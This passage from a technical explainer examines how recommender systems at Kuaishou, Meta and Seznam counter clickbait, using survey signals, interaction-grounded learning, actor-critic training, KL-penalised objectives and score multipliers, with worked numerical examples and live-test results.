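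Behavioural data would swamp so few answers, so the researchers gave the answers a path of their own through the network. The path begins with a *LoRA module*, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the output of a much larger model. If $h$ is the main model's internal description of a user and a video, and $h_{LoRA}$ is the adjustment, the ranking branch and the satisfaction branch receive

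$$h_{main}=h+\mathrm{sg}(h_{LoRA}),\qquad h_{satis}=\mathrm{sg}(h)+h_{LoRA}$$

where sg marks a stopped gradient. Both branches use both descriptions, but behavioural data can change only $h$ and questionnaire answers can change only $h_{LoRA}$. The satisfaction branch then learns to score videos with favourable answers above those with unfavourable ones.

A further loss carries these preferences into the ranking branch. It comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO starts from a familiar goal, which is to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best policy for that goal satisfies

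$$r(u,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid u)}{\pi_{ref}(x\mid u)}+\text{a term that is the same for every video}$$

The reward $r$ for showing video $x$ to user $u$ can thus be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and no separate reward model is necessary. When training compares a preferred video $x^+$ with a less preferred one $x^-$, the shared term cancels, and only the gap between the two videos matters. Write $m_\theta$ for the ranker's gap, $\log\pi_\theta(x^+)-\log\pi_\theta(x^-)$, and $m_{ref}$ for the same gap in the reference model. The loss is then

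$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{ref})}\big)$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Ordinary DPO uses a frozen copy of the model as $\pi_{ref}$. Kuaishou's ranker learns continuously, and a frozen copy would soon be out of date, so Li and colleagues put the satisfaction branch's current scores there instead.

This changes what the reference does. The loss always pushes the ranker to widen the gap between the two videos, and pushes hardest where the satisfaction branch separates them more clearly than the ranker does. It therefore pulls the ranker towards the questionnaire answers rather than holding it near its earlier behaviour, which is left to the ordinary loss on behavioural data. In offline tests, results improved as the researchers gave the DPO loss more weight, then worsened once it began to crowd out the behavioural data.

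Kuaishou tested the method for seven days in two parts of its service, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Change compared with the existing ranker | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire satisfaction | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Questionnaire dissatisfaction | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

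Satisfaction improved without any loss of watch time. Li and colleagues also rebuilt Google's satisfaction head on Kuaishou's data and compared it offline with Kuaishou's method. Kuaishou's method ranked videos closer to users' questionnaire answers on nearly every measure. In the first setting, it scored 0.373 on NDCG@5, which measures the order of the top five results, while Google's scored 0.348. They did not compare the two in a live test, and their version of Google's method may differ from the original.

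### Ratings now and judgements later

Kuaishou's question appears once a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would have seen enough to judge, and they argue that asking during the experience captures how people really feel. But this timing can miss clickbait. Someone who realises the trick after three seconds of a long video and swipes away never sees the question, while a viewer still waiting for the promised ending may tap "satisfied" before discovering that it never comes.

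In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared the answers with those to two other questions: whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth the user's time. Each question drew between 58,000 and 77,000 responses across 18 countries. The surveys appeared at random after videos that people had watched or skipped, which avoids the first of Kuaishou's problems.

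The new question partly overlapped with the other two, with correlations of 0.63 for "worth your time" and 0.58 for interests. It predicted whether a user came back the next day better than either of them or engagement signals did, and its advantage was largest for users with little history on the platform. In a 14-day A/B test, using a model of the answers in the final ranking stage improved engagement, retention and content quality.

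A next-day return is still an imperfect test of satisfaction. People return out of habit, and a video that stops before its climax gives viewers a strong reason to come back for "Part 2". All three questions also came right after the video, so the answers show what people expected to do, not what they thought of it a week later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes the settings and controls that users choose as the best evidence of what they value in the long run. Only a fraction of users use them, so the institute suggests the accounts people follow or subscribe to as a substitute.

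### Inferring satisfaction without asking

Platforms have long combined clicks, likes and comments using weights that engineers choose. Facebook once counted an emoji reaction as five likes. This approach relies on everyone meaning the same thing by the same reaction. *Interaction-grounded learning* (IGL) drops the weights and treats satisfaction as a hidden reward that the system must infer. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to recommenders whose users express themselves in different ways.

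In their version, the system observes a user $x$, shows an item $a$ and observes a reaction $y$, but never observes the reward $r$, which is 1 if the user is satisfied, 0 if indifferent and −1 if dissatisfied. The method predicts which item the system showed, given the user and the reaction. People scroll past most items, so a scroll gives little information about which item was shown, while a reaction that the user reserves for a few items gives much more.

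The researchers turn this idea into a test. If the user was indifferent, then

$$P(a\mid y,x)=\frac{P(r=0\mid a,x)\,P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a'}P(r=0\mid a',x)\,P(a'\mid x)}\le 2P(a\mid x)$$

The numerator is at most $P(a\mid x)$, the probability of showing the item in the first place. The denominator is the overall probability that the user is indifferent, which the method assumes is more than one half. If a system shows ten videos equally often, each starts with a probability of 10%, and after an indifferent reaction none can have a probability above 20%. If a reaction raises one video's probability to 60%, the user cannot have been indifferent to it.

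The test does not show whether that feeling was good or bad. To tell the difference, the method needs at least one reaction that is definitely negative, such as a dislike. When detected, such a reaction gets a reward of $-1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of bad experiences that produce one. All other detected reactions get +1. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, one bad experience in four scores −4 and the other three score +1, for an average of −0.25. With a reward of −1 instead of −4, the average would be +0.5, and the system would be rewarded for giving users bad experiences.

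The method depends on four assumptions:

- A given user's reaction depends on how satisfied they are and not on which item they saw.
- Each kind of reaction from a given user always means the same level of satisfaction.
- Users would be indifferent to more than half of the items if the system chose at random.
- Satisfied users never give the definitely negative reaction, while dissatisfied users sometimes do.

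Clickbait can break the second assumption. If the system records only clicks, it records the same reaction whether the article was good or disappointing, and no method can tell the two cases apart. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which people reading news online clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Engineers would have to record what happened after the click, for instance by treating a click followed by an immediate exit as a separate reaction.

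The first assumption can fail for news. A reader may mark a report on an injustice as "angry" and be glad to have read it. Yet the researchers used "angry" as the definitely negative reaction in a simulation built from Facebook posts by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times. They compared IGL with two systems optimized for emoji reactions or comments. Only IGL consistently chose posts that readers of all five outlets enjoyed, while optimizing for comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of them. But the researchers simulated the readers and decided which posts each group enjoyed partly from reaction counts, so the result shows that the method can work under its assumptions.

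A more realistic test used data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. IGL showed no clear difference from the reward that the company's engineers had built by hand. Its dislikes were 7% higher, but the 95% interval ran from 25% lower to 27% higher. Matching a hand-tuned reward without the tuning is still useful. In another comparison, IGL had 8% fewer dislikes than the baseline, while a system trained on clicks had 31% more. IGL also received slightly more clicks than the click-trained system.

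The researchers also tried a simpler version with two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied. It produced 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the hand-built reward. Dislikes are rare and depend strongly on the item, so they pass the test for a meaningful reaction, and the two-state version counted them as successes. An inferred reward can therefore favor items that users dislike even when the system learns as designed.

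### Guarantees and longer interactions

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove that their method learns a good policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave such a proof for a related method in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They found that a sharp threshold can fail badly with limited data, because a tiny error in an estimated probability can flip the inferred reward from 0 to 1, so they replaced it with a gradual rise. If there are ten items, the best item satisfies users at least 90% of the time, and the satisfaction rates sum to at most 1, the inferred reward is 0 up to a probability of about 0.51 and then climbs to 1 at 0.9. An error of 0.01 in the probability then changes the reward by at most 0.025.

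If the probabilities are exact, this inferred reward never exceeds the true one, and the two are equal for the best item. This partly addresses the worry about exploitation, because a policy gains nothing by choosing items that only seem satisfying. Estimation errors can still make the reward too high, but the reward changes gradually, which limits their effect. Google's reward changes abruptly at a cut-off of 0.75, so a small error near that point can remove or restore an item's whole reward.

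The proof bounds *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Over $T$ recommendations, regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero. Cutting the bound on this average to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many recommendations.

All these versions of IGL treat each recommendation separately. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interactions with several steps, where the user reacts only at the end. The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final situation and sets aside those it can rarely reach. In the remaining situations, it tries final actions at random, learns to guess the action from the user's reaction, and infers the reward from those guesses. It then trains a policy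 for the whole sequence. The bound on total regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, so cutting the bound on average regret tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many interactions.

In an artificial three-step problem, some users gave reversed feedback, so a positive signal meant failure. After 40,000 rounds, the policy's average reward was close to 0.70, and the best possible was 0.729. A second experiment used about 3,700 samples from restaurant and film booking dialogues. The system had to ask a clarifying question and then make the right booking. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

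These methods would be harder to apply to a news feed. Both methods with proofs allow only two levels of reward, and the two-level version was the one that increased dislikes in the image recommender. The multi-step method also assumes that an action has the same effect on what happens next for every user, but one reader may ignore a clickbait title that makes another close the app. It does not use reactions from before the final step, although a feed collects them after every item. Zhang and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

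## Training a ranking model with an actor and a critic

Blahut and colleagues used the clickbait reward in an actor-critic method and tested it on Seznam's news feed. Blahut and Koupil (2024) reported in *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* that the feed had 1.8 million daily users, 450 publishers and about 2,000 new items a day. At peak times it handled 3,000 requests per second, each with a time limit in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Any correction for clickbait therefore has to add very little computation during ranking. Retraining the ranker meets that condition because a retrained model of the same design takes no longer to run.

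### The ranker before retraining

A light retrieval model picks the candidates. It represents each article as a list of 128 numbers and each user as the average of the lists for the articles in their history, then looks for articles whose numbers match the user's. The ranker that scores these candidates is a Deep and Cross Network V2, which combines two kinds of layer. Cross layers multiply input features by one another, so the network can learn that a combination matters, such as a sports fan and a football headline. Ordinary deep layers learn patterns that such products miss. Blahut and colleagues combine the network's predictions of pCTR and reading time into a ranking score:

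$$s=p_{time}^{\;\left(p_{CTR}^{\,0.8}\right)}$$

Sorting by $s$ gives the same order as sorting by its logarithm, $p_{CTR}^{0.8}\ln p_{time}$. Assuming the model measures time in seconds, the invented bait title from earlier, with a pCTR of 0.08 and 20 seconds of reading per click, has a logarithmic score of 0.40. The honest title, with a pCTR of 0.04 and 60 seconds, scores 0.31. The bait title ranks higher even though it gets less total reading time, because the logarithm shrinks differences in time. Tripling the reading time from 20 to 60 seconds raises this score by 37%, while doubling the pCTR raises it by 74%. This may help explain why clickbait persisted in a feed that already predicted reading time.

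The clickbait reward changes this order by changing pCTR. If the honest title's pCTR stayed at 0.04, the clickbait title would rank below it once its own pCTR dropped from 0.08 to about 0.059.

### The training loop

The method uses three models. The actor is the ranker itself, the critic learns to estimate the clickbait reward, and a frozen copy of the ranker serves as the reference model. In each round, the system samples articles from the catalogue and updates the critic and the actor with two losses:

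$$L_{critic}=\text{mean of }(\bar R-r)^2$$

$$L_{actor}=w_{KL}\,D_{KL}(p_{frozen}\,\|\,p_{actor})-w_R\,\bar R$$

Here $r$ is the clickbait reward $L_R$, with its printed sign corrected as explained earlier, and $\bar R$ is the critic's estimate of it. The weights $w_{KL}$ and $w_R$ balance staying close to the old ranker against earning more reward.

The paper is short and gives no pseudocode. The version below is a reconstruction, and its comments mark the steps that are inferred.

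```
frozen = copy of the current ranker
actor  = the ranker to retrain
critic = a new network

repeat:
    sample articles from the catalogue
    pair each article with a user               # inferred
    for each pair:
        c  = clickbait score of the title
        p  = the actor's pCTR
        p0 = the frozen copy's pCTR
        r  = log((1 - c) / c) * (2 * p - 1)
        R  = critic(user, article, c, p)        # inputs inferred
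    update the critic to reduce the mean of (R - r)^2
    update the actor to reduce the mean of
        w_KL * KL(p0, p) - w_R * R              # KL over click / no click inferred
```

The largest gap in the paper is how the critic's estimate influences the actor. The term $-w_R\bar R$ can affect the actor's training only if $\bar R$ depends on the actor's parameters. The reconstruction therefore gives the critic the actor's pCTR as an input. Training can then compute how much $\bar R$ would change if pCTR rose slightly, and use that slope to update the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Page-wise Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2018) links its actor and critic in a similar way. Seznam's two models might instead share some layers, which would be riskier because training could raise the critic's estimate by changing those layers without changing any ranking.

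Blahut and colleagues also do not report the critic's design, the value of either weight, the number of articles per round, or whether ordinary training on clicks continues alongside the loop.

The table shows how the parts interact in one update for the two titles. Suppose that $w_{KL}=1$ and $w_R=0.1$, that the critic is accurate, and that the actor starts out identical to the frozen copy. The update is a step of size 1 on the actor's raw output, which a sigmoid turns into pCTR.

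| Invented example | Honest title | Bait title |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait score $c$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| pCTR before the update | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| Reward $r$ | −2.02 | +1.85 |
| Change in $r$ per unit of pCTR | +4.39 | −4.39 |
| pCTR after one update | 0.0407 | 0.0777 |
| pCTR where training settles | 0.068 | 0.057 |

The update raises the honest title's pCTR and lowers the bait's, even though the bait has the higher reward, because, as explained earlier, only the slopes matter here. The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, when the actor and the frozen copy still make the same predictions. Its effect grows as their predictions diverge, until it balances the effect of the reward.

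The settling points, 0.068 and 0.057, match those calculated earlier for a supervised model with a clickbait penalty of weight 0.1. When the frozen model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the KL penalty has the same slope as a cross-entropy loss on clicks that occur at the frozen model's predicted rate. If the reconstruction is right and the frozen copy is accurate, the actor-critic method should lead to the same predictions as the simpler supervised penalty. Any differences in practice would come from the choice of training articles or from errors in the critic and the frozen copy.

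### Reaching articles that nobody has clicked

Seznam tried the method to improve its choice of articles. According to Blahut and colleagues, the company's supervised penalty punished strongly clickbaity articles but could learn only from interactions with them. About seven new items enter the feed between training updates, which run every five minutes, and they have no interactions at first. The retrieval model's numbers for such items are virtually random, according to Blahut and Koupil, so Seznam inserts new items into users' feeds at random until they have collected enough reactions. A new clickbait article can therefore attract clicks before the penalty has any data on it.

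Sampling from the catalogue removes this delay. The classifier needs only the title, so it can give a new article a clickbait score at publication, and the loop can then lower the article's pCTR before anyone sees it. Engineers can also adjust the strength of the effect by changing how they sample, for instance by drawing new articles more often.

However, the KL penalty works less well for new articles. The frozen copy has never trained on them, so its predictions are partly guesses, and the penalty keeps the actor close to those guesses. The copy also goes out of date quickly in a feed with 2,000 new items a day. But if it were regularly replaced with the latest actor, the reward could move the actor's predictions further after each replacement. With the weights in the example, the honest title's pCTR would settle at 0.068 with the first copy and at 0.111 with the second, although its true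 click rate is 0.04. Continued training on real clicks would counteract this drift. Blahut and colleagues do not say whether or how they refreshed the copy.

### Alignment in one step

This method was modeled on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies use to train language models. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the language model's score while keeping it close to its original version. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that writes explanations for recommendations. Its KL penalty of weight 0.05 keeps the text natural while training raises the reward.

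Choosing the weight of a KL penalty amounts to choosing a limit on how far the model may move from a reference model. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) proves that the best policy under a given penalty is also the best among all policies that are no further from the reference model than it is. A penalty is easier to add to a loss than a fixed limit, though it is harder to interpret.

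In RLHF for language models, a reward model has to estimate what people would think of an answer nobody has rated, whereas Seznam can calculate its reward exactly from the clickbait score and pCTR. Seznam's method also treats each recommendation as a one-step problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) shows that this is reasonable when all items have similar effects on what happens later, because an accurate prediction of the immediate response then ranks them nearly correctly. Clickbait that drives users away breaks this condition. Seznam's reward penalises such titles because the classifier recognises their style, so it would give the same penalty to an equally clickbaity title that users enjoyed.

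### What a critic gains and what it risks

A critic is most useful when rewards are noisy. The two titles in the example average 2.4 and 1.6 seconds of reading per impression, and each would need about 1,050 impressions before the difference was twice its standard error. A critic can learn from all past impressions, including those of similar articles, and immediately give the actor an estimate close to 2.4 or 1.6. The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) names high variance and slow learning as the main problems of REINFORCE.

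Seznam's reward has no such noise. Once the system knows $c$ and pCTR, the formula gives the reward and its slope exactly, so engineers could train the actor directly on the formula. In the reconstructed loop, the critic does not reduce the amount of data needed and can only add errors. Blahut and colleagues do not explain why they included a critic.

Errors in the critic's slope can be hard to notice, because the critic learns to predict the *level* of the reward while the actor uses its *slope*. When the bait's pCTR falls from 0.08 to 0.07, its reward rises by only 0.04, from 1.85 to 1.89. A critic that ignored pCTR and predicted 1.85 for every title with a score of 0.9 would therefore have a very small squared error, but its slope would be zero and the actor would learn nothing from it. If the slope had the wrong sign, the actor would promote bait while the critic's loss stayed low. Engineers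 can check for this by comparing the critic's slope with the one from the formula.

Critics trained on users' behaviour carry the same risk as predicted survey ratings, because the actor will favour whatever they overrate. Their estimates are often wrong for items that rarely or never appear in the logs. *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) identifies this as a common failure of simple actor-critic methods and limits it with a KL constraint that keeps the policy near the one that collected the data. Correcting the estimates with logged outcomes may not be enough. In the experiments of *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), such a correction reduced the overestimation only slightly, and a test based on the corrected estimates still approved almost half of the unsafe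 policies.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system for advertising bids that was trained with some practical precautions. Its engineers trained the critic for 300,000 steps before the actor began to learn from it, and set the actor's learning rate at a tenth of the critic's. Training also lowered the critic's estimates for bids outside the range in the data. The engineers then checked the estimates against actual returns. In a live test of about 50 billion impressions, the system improved its main measure by 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.30%.

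### Earlier actor-critic recommenders

Researchers first turned to actor-critic methods because catalogues are large. A method with only a critic has to estimate the value of every item before it can choose the best, which takes too long with millions of items. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with DeepPage, which recommends a whole page of ten products at once. The actor produces ten lists of numbers that describe ideal products and their positions on the page. The system replaces each list with the most similar real product, and the critic estimates the total reward that the page will bring, now and later. The reward is 5 for a purchase, 1 for a click and 0 for a skipped product.

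Training then uses the critic's gradient to adjust the actor's ideal products. This works when the system can show users the pages it designs, but in old logs the pages are already fixed, so the actor's proposals could be unrelated to the recorded rewards. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a training step that pulls the proposals towards the products users saw.

DeepPage was tested on old shopping sessions and in a simulator. In simulated sessions of ten pages, a standard actor-critic method did about as well as a network that predicted the next click or purchase. In sessions of 50 pages, the actor-critic method did clearly better than the network, and DeepPage did better than both. Simulated shoppers may not react as real ones do, so these results support planning ahead only under the simulator's assumptions.

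*Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Xin, Arapakis and colleagues, 2020) describes an actor that learns to predict which item the user will choose next, as an ordinary recommender does. A critic estimates the total reward that follows each choice, and training multiplies the actor's prediction loss by that estimate. Choices that lead to purchases therefore influence the actor more than choices that lead only to clicks.

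The weights tended to favor items early in a session, because more rewards were still to come. Xin and Arapakis (2021), in *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*, corrected this by using the advantage, which is the critic's estimate for the chosen item minus the average estimate for that item and ten others drawn at random. Suppose the critic gives an early choice a value of 5 when the average is 4.8, and a late choice a value of 1 when the average is 0.2. The early choice has the higher value, but its advantage is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the late choice.

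On 200,000 shopping sessions, the three versions of one network placed the correct item among their top five recommendations at these rates:

| Training method | Items later purchased | Items clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 39.9% | 28.8% |
| Weighted by the critic's estimate | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| Weighted by the advantage | 45.1% | 32.9% |

These offline results show how well each version predicted past choices, not how users would respond to its recommendations. They do suggest that rewarding what follows a click need not make click predictions worse.

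Xin and Arapakis limited the damage a bad critic could do. They stopped the gradient so that training the actor cannot shift the critic's estimates in the actor's favor, and they waited for the critic to become stable before using its weights. They also trained two copies of the critic. One copy picks the item with the highest estimated value at the next step, and the other estimates that item's value, so an item that one copy overrates does not automatically get an inflated score. The drawback of these safeguards is that the actor still learns mainly by imitating past choices. Unlike Seznam's sampling, the method cannot single out a promising article that nobody has opened.

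### Keeping secondary goals above a floor

All these methods combine different outcomes in one reward, and rare outcomes can get lost in the sum. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, studied this problem at Kuaishou, where every view produces some watch time but dozens of views may pass without a like or a share. They set watch time as the main goal and gave each other response a minimum:

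$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[V_1^\pi(s)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[V_i^\pi(s)]\ge C_i,\quad i=2,\dots,m$$

$V_1^\pi$ is the expected total watch time under policy $\pi$, the other $V_i^\pi$ are the expected totals of the other responses, and $C_i$ is the floor for response $i$. A ranking model could use the same form to limit clickbait, for example by maximising reading time while keeping satisfied survey answers above a set level.

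The usual approach is to add each secondary response to the reward with a weight and search for weights that satisfy the constraints. The search is slow because every trial requires more training, and it gets harder with every added constraint. A single critic for the combined reward also learns little about rare responses. Cai and colleagues instead trained a separate critic for each response. For the actor, they first trained one policy to optimize each secondary response, then trained the main policy for watch time with a KL constraint that keeps it close to these policies.

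With one secondary policy $\pi_2$, the best main policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_2(a\mid s)\,e^{A_1/\lambda}$$

$A_1$ is the advantage in watch time, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose a policy trained on satisfaction shows a bait video 40% of the time and an honest one 60% of the time, and their values of $A_1$ are +1 and −1 respectively. The main policy then shows the bait video 83% of the time when $\lambda=1$, 50% when $\lambda=5$ and 42% when $\lambda=20$.

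Offline estimates on Kuaishou data showed that a combined reward can hide an increase in negative feedback. Users pressed the "hate" button on about one view in 2,000. Compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommendations, the single-critic method increased "hate" presses by 28%, while the same method with separate critics reduced them by 8%. The two-stage method reduced them by 19% and had the highest watch time.

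The researchers then tested the methods live against Kuaishou's existing ranker. They trained each method for a couple of days and measured the results over one day.

| Change compared with the existing ranker | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, one critic | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
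| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method gained the most watch time and kept most of the first stage's gains in shares and downloads. Comments fell by 0.619%, though Cai and colleagues consider changes in interactions significant only from about 1%. The drop still points to a weakness in the method, because the second stage never checks the floors $C_i$. It protects interactions only by keeping the main policy close to one that earns many of them. The live version also used a single policy for shares, downloads and comments together, so a gain in one could offset a loss in another. A platform that needed a firm limit on clickbait would have to measure clickbait directly and strengthen the constraint whenever the limit was broken.

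Such limits also need attention after launch. *ACT* (2025), which describes a system YouTube uses to enforce them, notes that adding a feature or changing a model's design can push a secondary measure below its minimum. Resetting the weights by hand for every experiment takes too long, so the system does it automatically. Keeping secondary measures steady also makes experiments easier to interpret, because a gain in the main goal could otherwise come from an unnoticed loss elsewhere.

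## How the actor-critic method compared with simpler corrections

Blahut and colleagues tested their actor-critic method on live traffic alongside three simpler corrections. One multiplies each article's final score by a factor that shrinks as the clickbait score rises. Another adds a small side network to the ranker during training and sets that network's input to zero when serving. The third trains the ranker with a clickbait penalty. The researchers judged that the multiplier offered the best trade-off and that the actor-critic method fell short of their hopes.

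### The three alternatives

The multiplier is a form of post-processing, so the ranker itself stays the same. For an article with clickbait score $c$, the factor is

$$f(c)=(1-w)+\frac{w}{1+\left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{1-\frac{2(c-h)}{l-h}}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how far the factor can fall. Most of the fall happens between the clickbait scores $h$ and $l$, with a share $d$ of it below $h$ and the same share above $l$. Seznam used $h=0.1$, $l=0.5$, $w=0.6$ and $d=0.03$, which makes the formula approximately $0.4+0.6/(1+e^{17.4(c-0.3)})$.

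| Clickbait score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

A title at 0.5 gets almost the same penalty as the most blatant bait, even though the classifier may simply be unsure about it.

Multiplying a score by 0.4 is a severe penalty in Seznam's ranking formula because scores tend to be close together. If the model measures reading time in seconds, the invented bait title from earlier scores 1.49 and the honest title 1.37 before the multiplier, and 0.60 and 1.34 after it. An honest article with no chance of a click scores 1 before the multiplier. To outrank it, a bait title that holds readers for 20 seconds would need a pCTR of about 22%.

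The side network, or *shallow tower*, comes from YouTube. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a ranking system that uses this kind of design to reduce selection biases, such as users' tendency to click whatever is at the top. In Seznam's version, the main network produces a raw output $m(x)$ from an article's and user's features $x$, and a single extra layer produces $b(c)$ from the clickbait score. During training, the model predicts a click with probability

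$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m(x)+b(c))}}$$

$b(c)$ is meant to account for the extra clicks that clickbait attracts, so that $m(x)$ represents real interest. When serving articles, the system sets $c$ to zero for all of them. If the layer had learned to add $0.5c$, the bait title's pCTR would drop from 0.080 to 0.053 and the honest title's from 0.040 to 0.038. But training determines the 0.5, so engineers cannot adjust the strength of the correction.

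The side network may also fail to capture the whole effect of clickbait. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses similar models that separate an item's relevance from the effect of its position on the page. It finds that click data can separate the two only if the same documents, or documents with similar features, appear in different positions. An article can change position between showings, but its title and clickbait score normally stay the same, so the model has to learn from similar articles with different clickbait scores. If the main network can detect clickbait from other features, such as the publisher, it can learn part of the effect itself, and setting $c$ to zero will not remove that part.

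The third alternative, the *auxiliary loss*, is the supervised penalty based on $L_R$ that Seznam used before it tried reinforcement learning. Blahut and colleagues also tried giving clickbait articles less weight in the training data, but found the auxiliary loss more promising.

### What the live tests found

The table gives each method's change relative to the existing system. Seznam sorted articles into three categories by clickbait score and calculated every measure per user. A lower bounce rate is better.

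| Measure | Multiplier | Side network | Auxiliary loss | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clickbait impressions | +32.9% | +3.3% | +47.5% | +55.0% |
| Light clickbait impressions | −20.1% | −3.4% | −35.9% | −37.3% |
| Heavy clickbait impressions | −77.9% | −12.1% | −81.4% | −43.5% |
| CTR | −4.2% | +0.9% | −22.0% | −27.6% |
| Clicks | −2.9% | −0.6% | −14.7% | −14.6% |
| Reading time | −1.5% | +0.8% | +2.2% | −3.2% |
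| Bounce rate | −3.3% | −0.3% | −13.1% | −6.1% |

The multiplier removed far more heavy clickbait than the actor-critic method and lost only a fifth as many clicks. Clicks are a poor measure of success here, though, because Seznam wanted to prevent some of the clicks that were lost. The auxiliary loss did best on reading time and bounce rate. Its changes in clicks and bounce rate together imply about 26% fewer bounces, compared with 20% for the actor-critic method and 6% for the multiplier. A platform that cared mainly about reducing the number of disappointed readers could reasonably choose the auxiliary loss.

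However, most of the lost clicks were probably not bounces. Suppose that 20 of every 100 clicks used to bounce. The auxiliary loss would then have removed about 15 clicks, only 5 of them bounces. Some of the other 10 may have led to articles that people were glad to read.

The actor-critic method is hard to defend. It reduced clicks as much as the auxiliary loss did, removed about half as much heavy clickbait and reduced reading time. Its figures for clicks and click-through rate also imply that users saw roughly 18% more items, so they scrolled further but found less to read. It did slightly better than the auxiliary loss only in reducing light clickbait and promoting non-clickbait.

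The reward may explain why both trained methods lost so many clicks. $L_R$ favours plainer titles even among honest ones. For example, two articles might have clickbait scores of 0.01 and 0.1, with 4% of users willing to click each. With the earlier example's penalty weight of 0.1, training would settle at a pCTR of 0.169 for the first and 0.068 for the second. The model would therefore rank the first well above the second, although users are equally likely to click either. The multiplier changes their relative scores by only 1.4%, so the ranker almost entirely determines the order of honest articles.

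Errors in the critic could explain why the actor-critic method did worse than the auxiliary loss. The reward penalizes titles with the highest clickbait scores most, and consistent with this, the auxiliary loss cut heavy clickbait by more than twice as much as light clickbait. The actor-critic method cut the two by similar amounts. A critic that did not clearly distinguish light from heavy clickbait would produce this pattern, but Blahut and colleagues do not report the checks that could confirm this explanation.

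Blahut and colleagues report only one setting for each method, chosen after a long series of earlier trials, so the table cannot show whether a gentler actor-critic setting would have matched the multiplier. They say they chose the size and length of each test with statistical significance in mind, but they don't report the sizes, the lengths or any confidence intervals. The side network's 0.3% drop in bounce rate could therefore be noise, though the 77.9% drop in heavy clickbait almost certainly isn't. The same classifier supplied the penalties and measured the clickbait, so when an honest title that it mistook for clickbait disappears, that counts as a success. The results include no user surveys and no measure of whether users came back.

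### Why a multiplier can rival reinforcement learning

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the ideal outcome of a common form of reinforcement learning *is* a multiplier. Suppose a system makes one recommendation and receives its reward at once. Let $p(a)$ be the old policy's probability of recommending article $a$, $q(a)$ the new policy's probability and $r(a)$ the reward. The goal is the same one that DPO starts from, the average reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

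$$\sum_a q(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one article to another cannot improve the total. This means that $r(a)-\beta\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$ must have the same value for every article. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best new policy is therefore the old one with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Training a network towards the same goal can at best reach this policy, which a server can calculate directly.

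The formula is much older than recommender systems. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, through control theory, to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the old policy as a prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as new evidence.

In the invented example below, the reward is $-c$ and $\beta$ is 0.5.

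| Article | Old probability | Clickbait score | Factor $e^{-c/0.5}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.549 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.40 |

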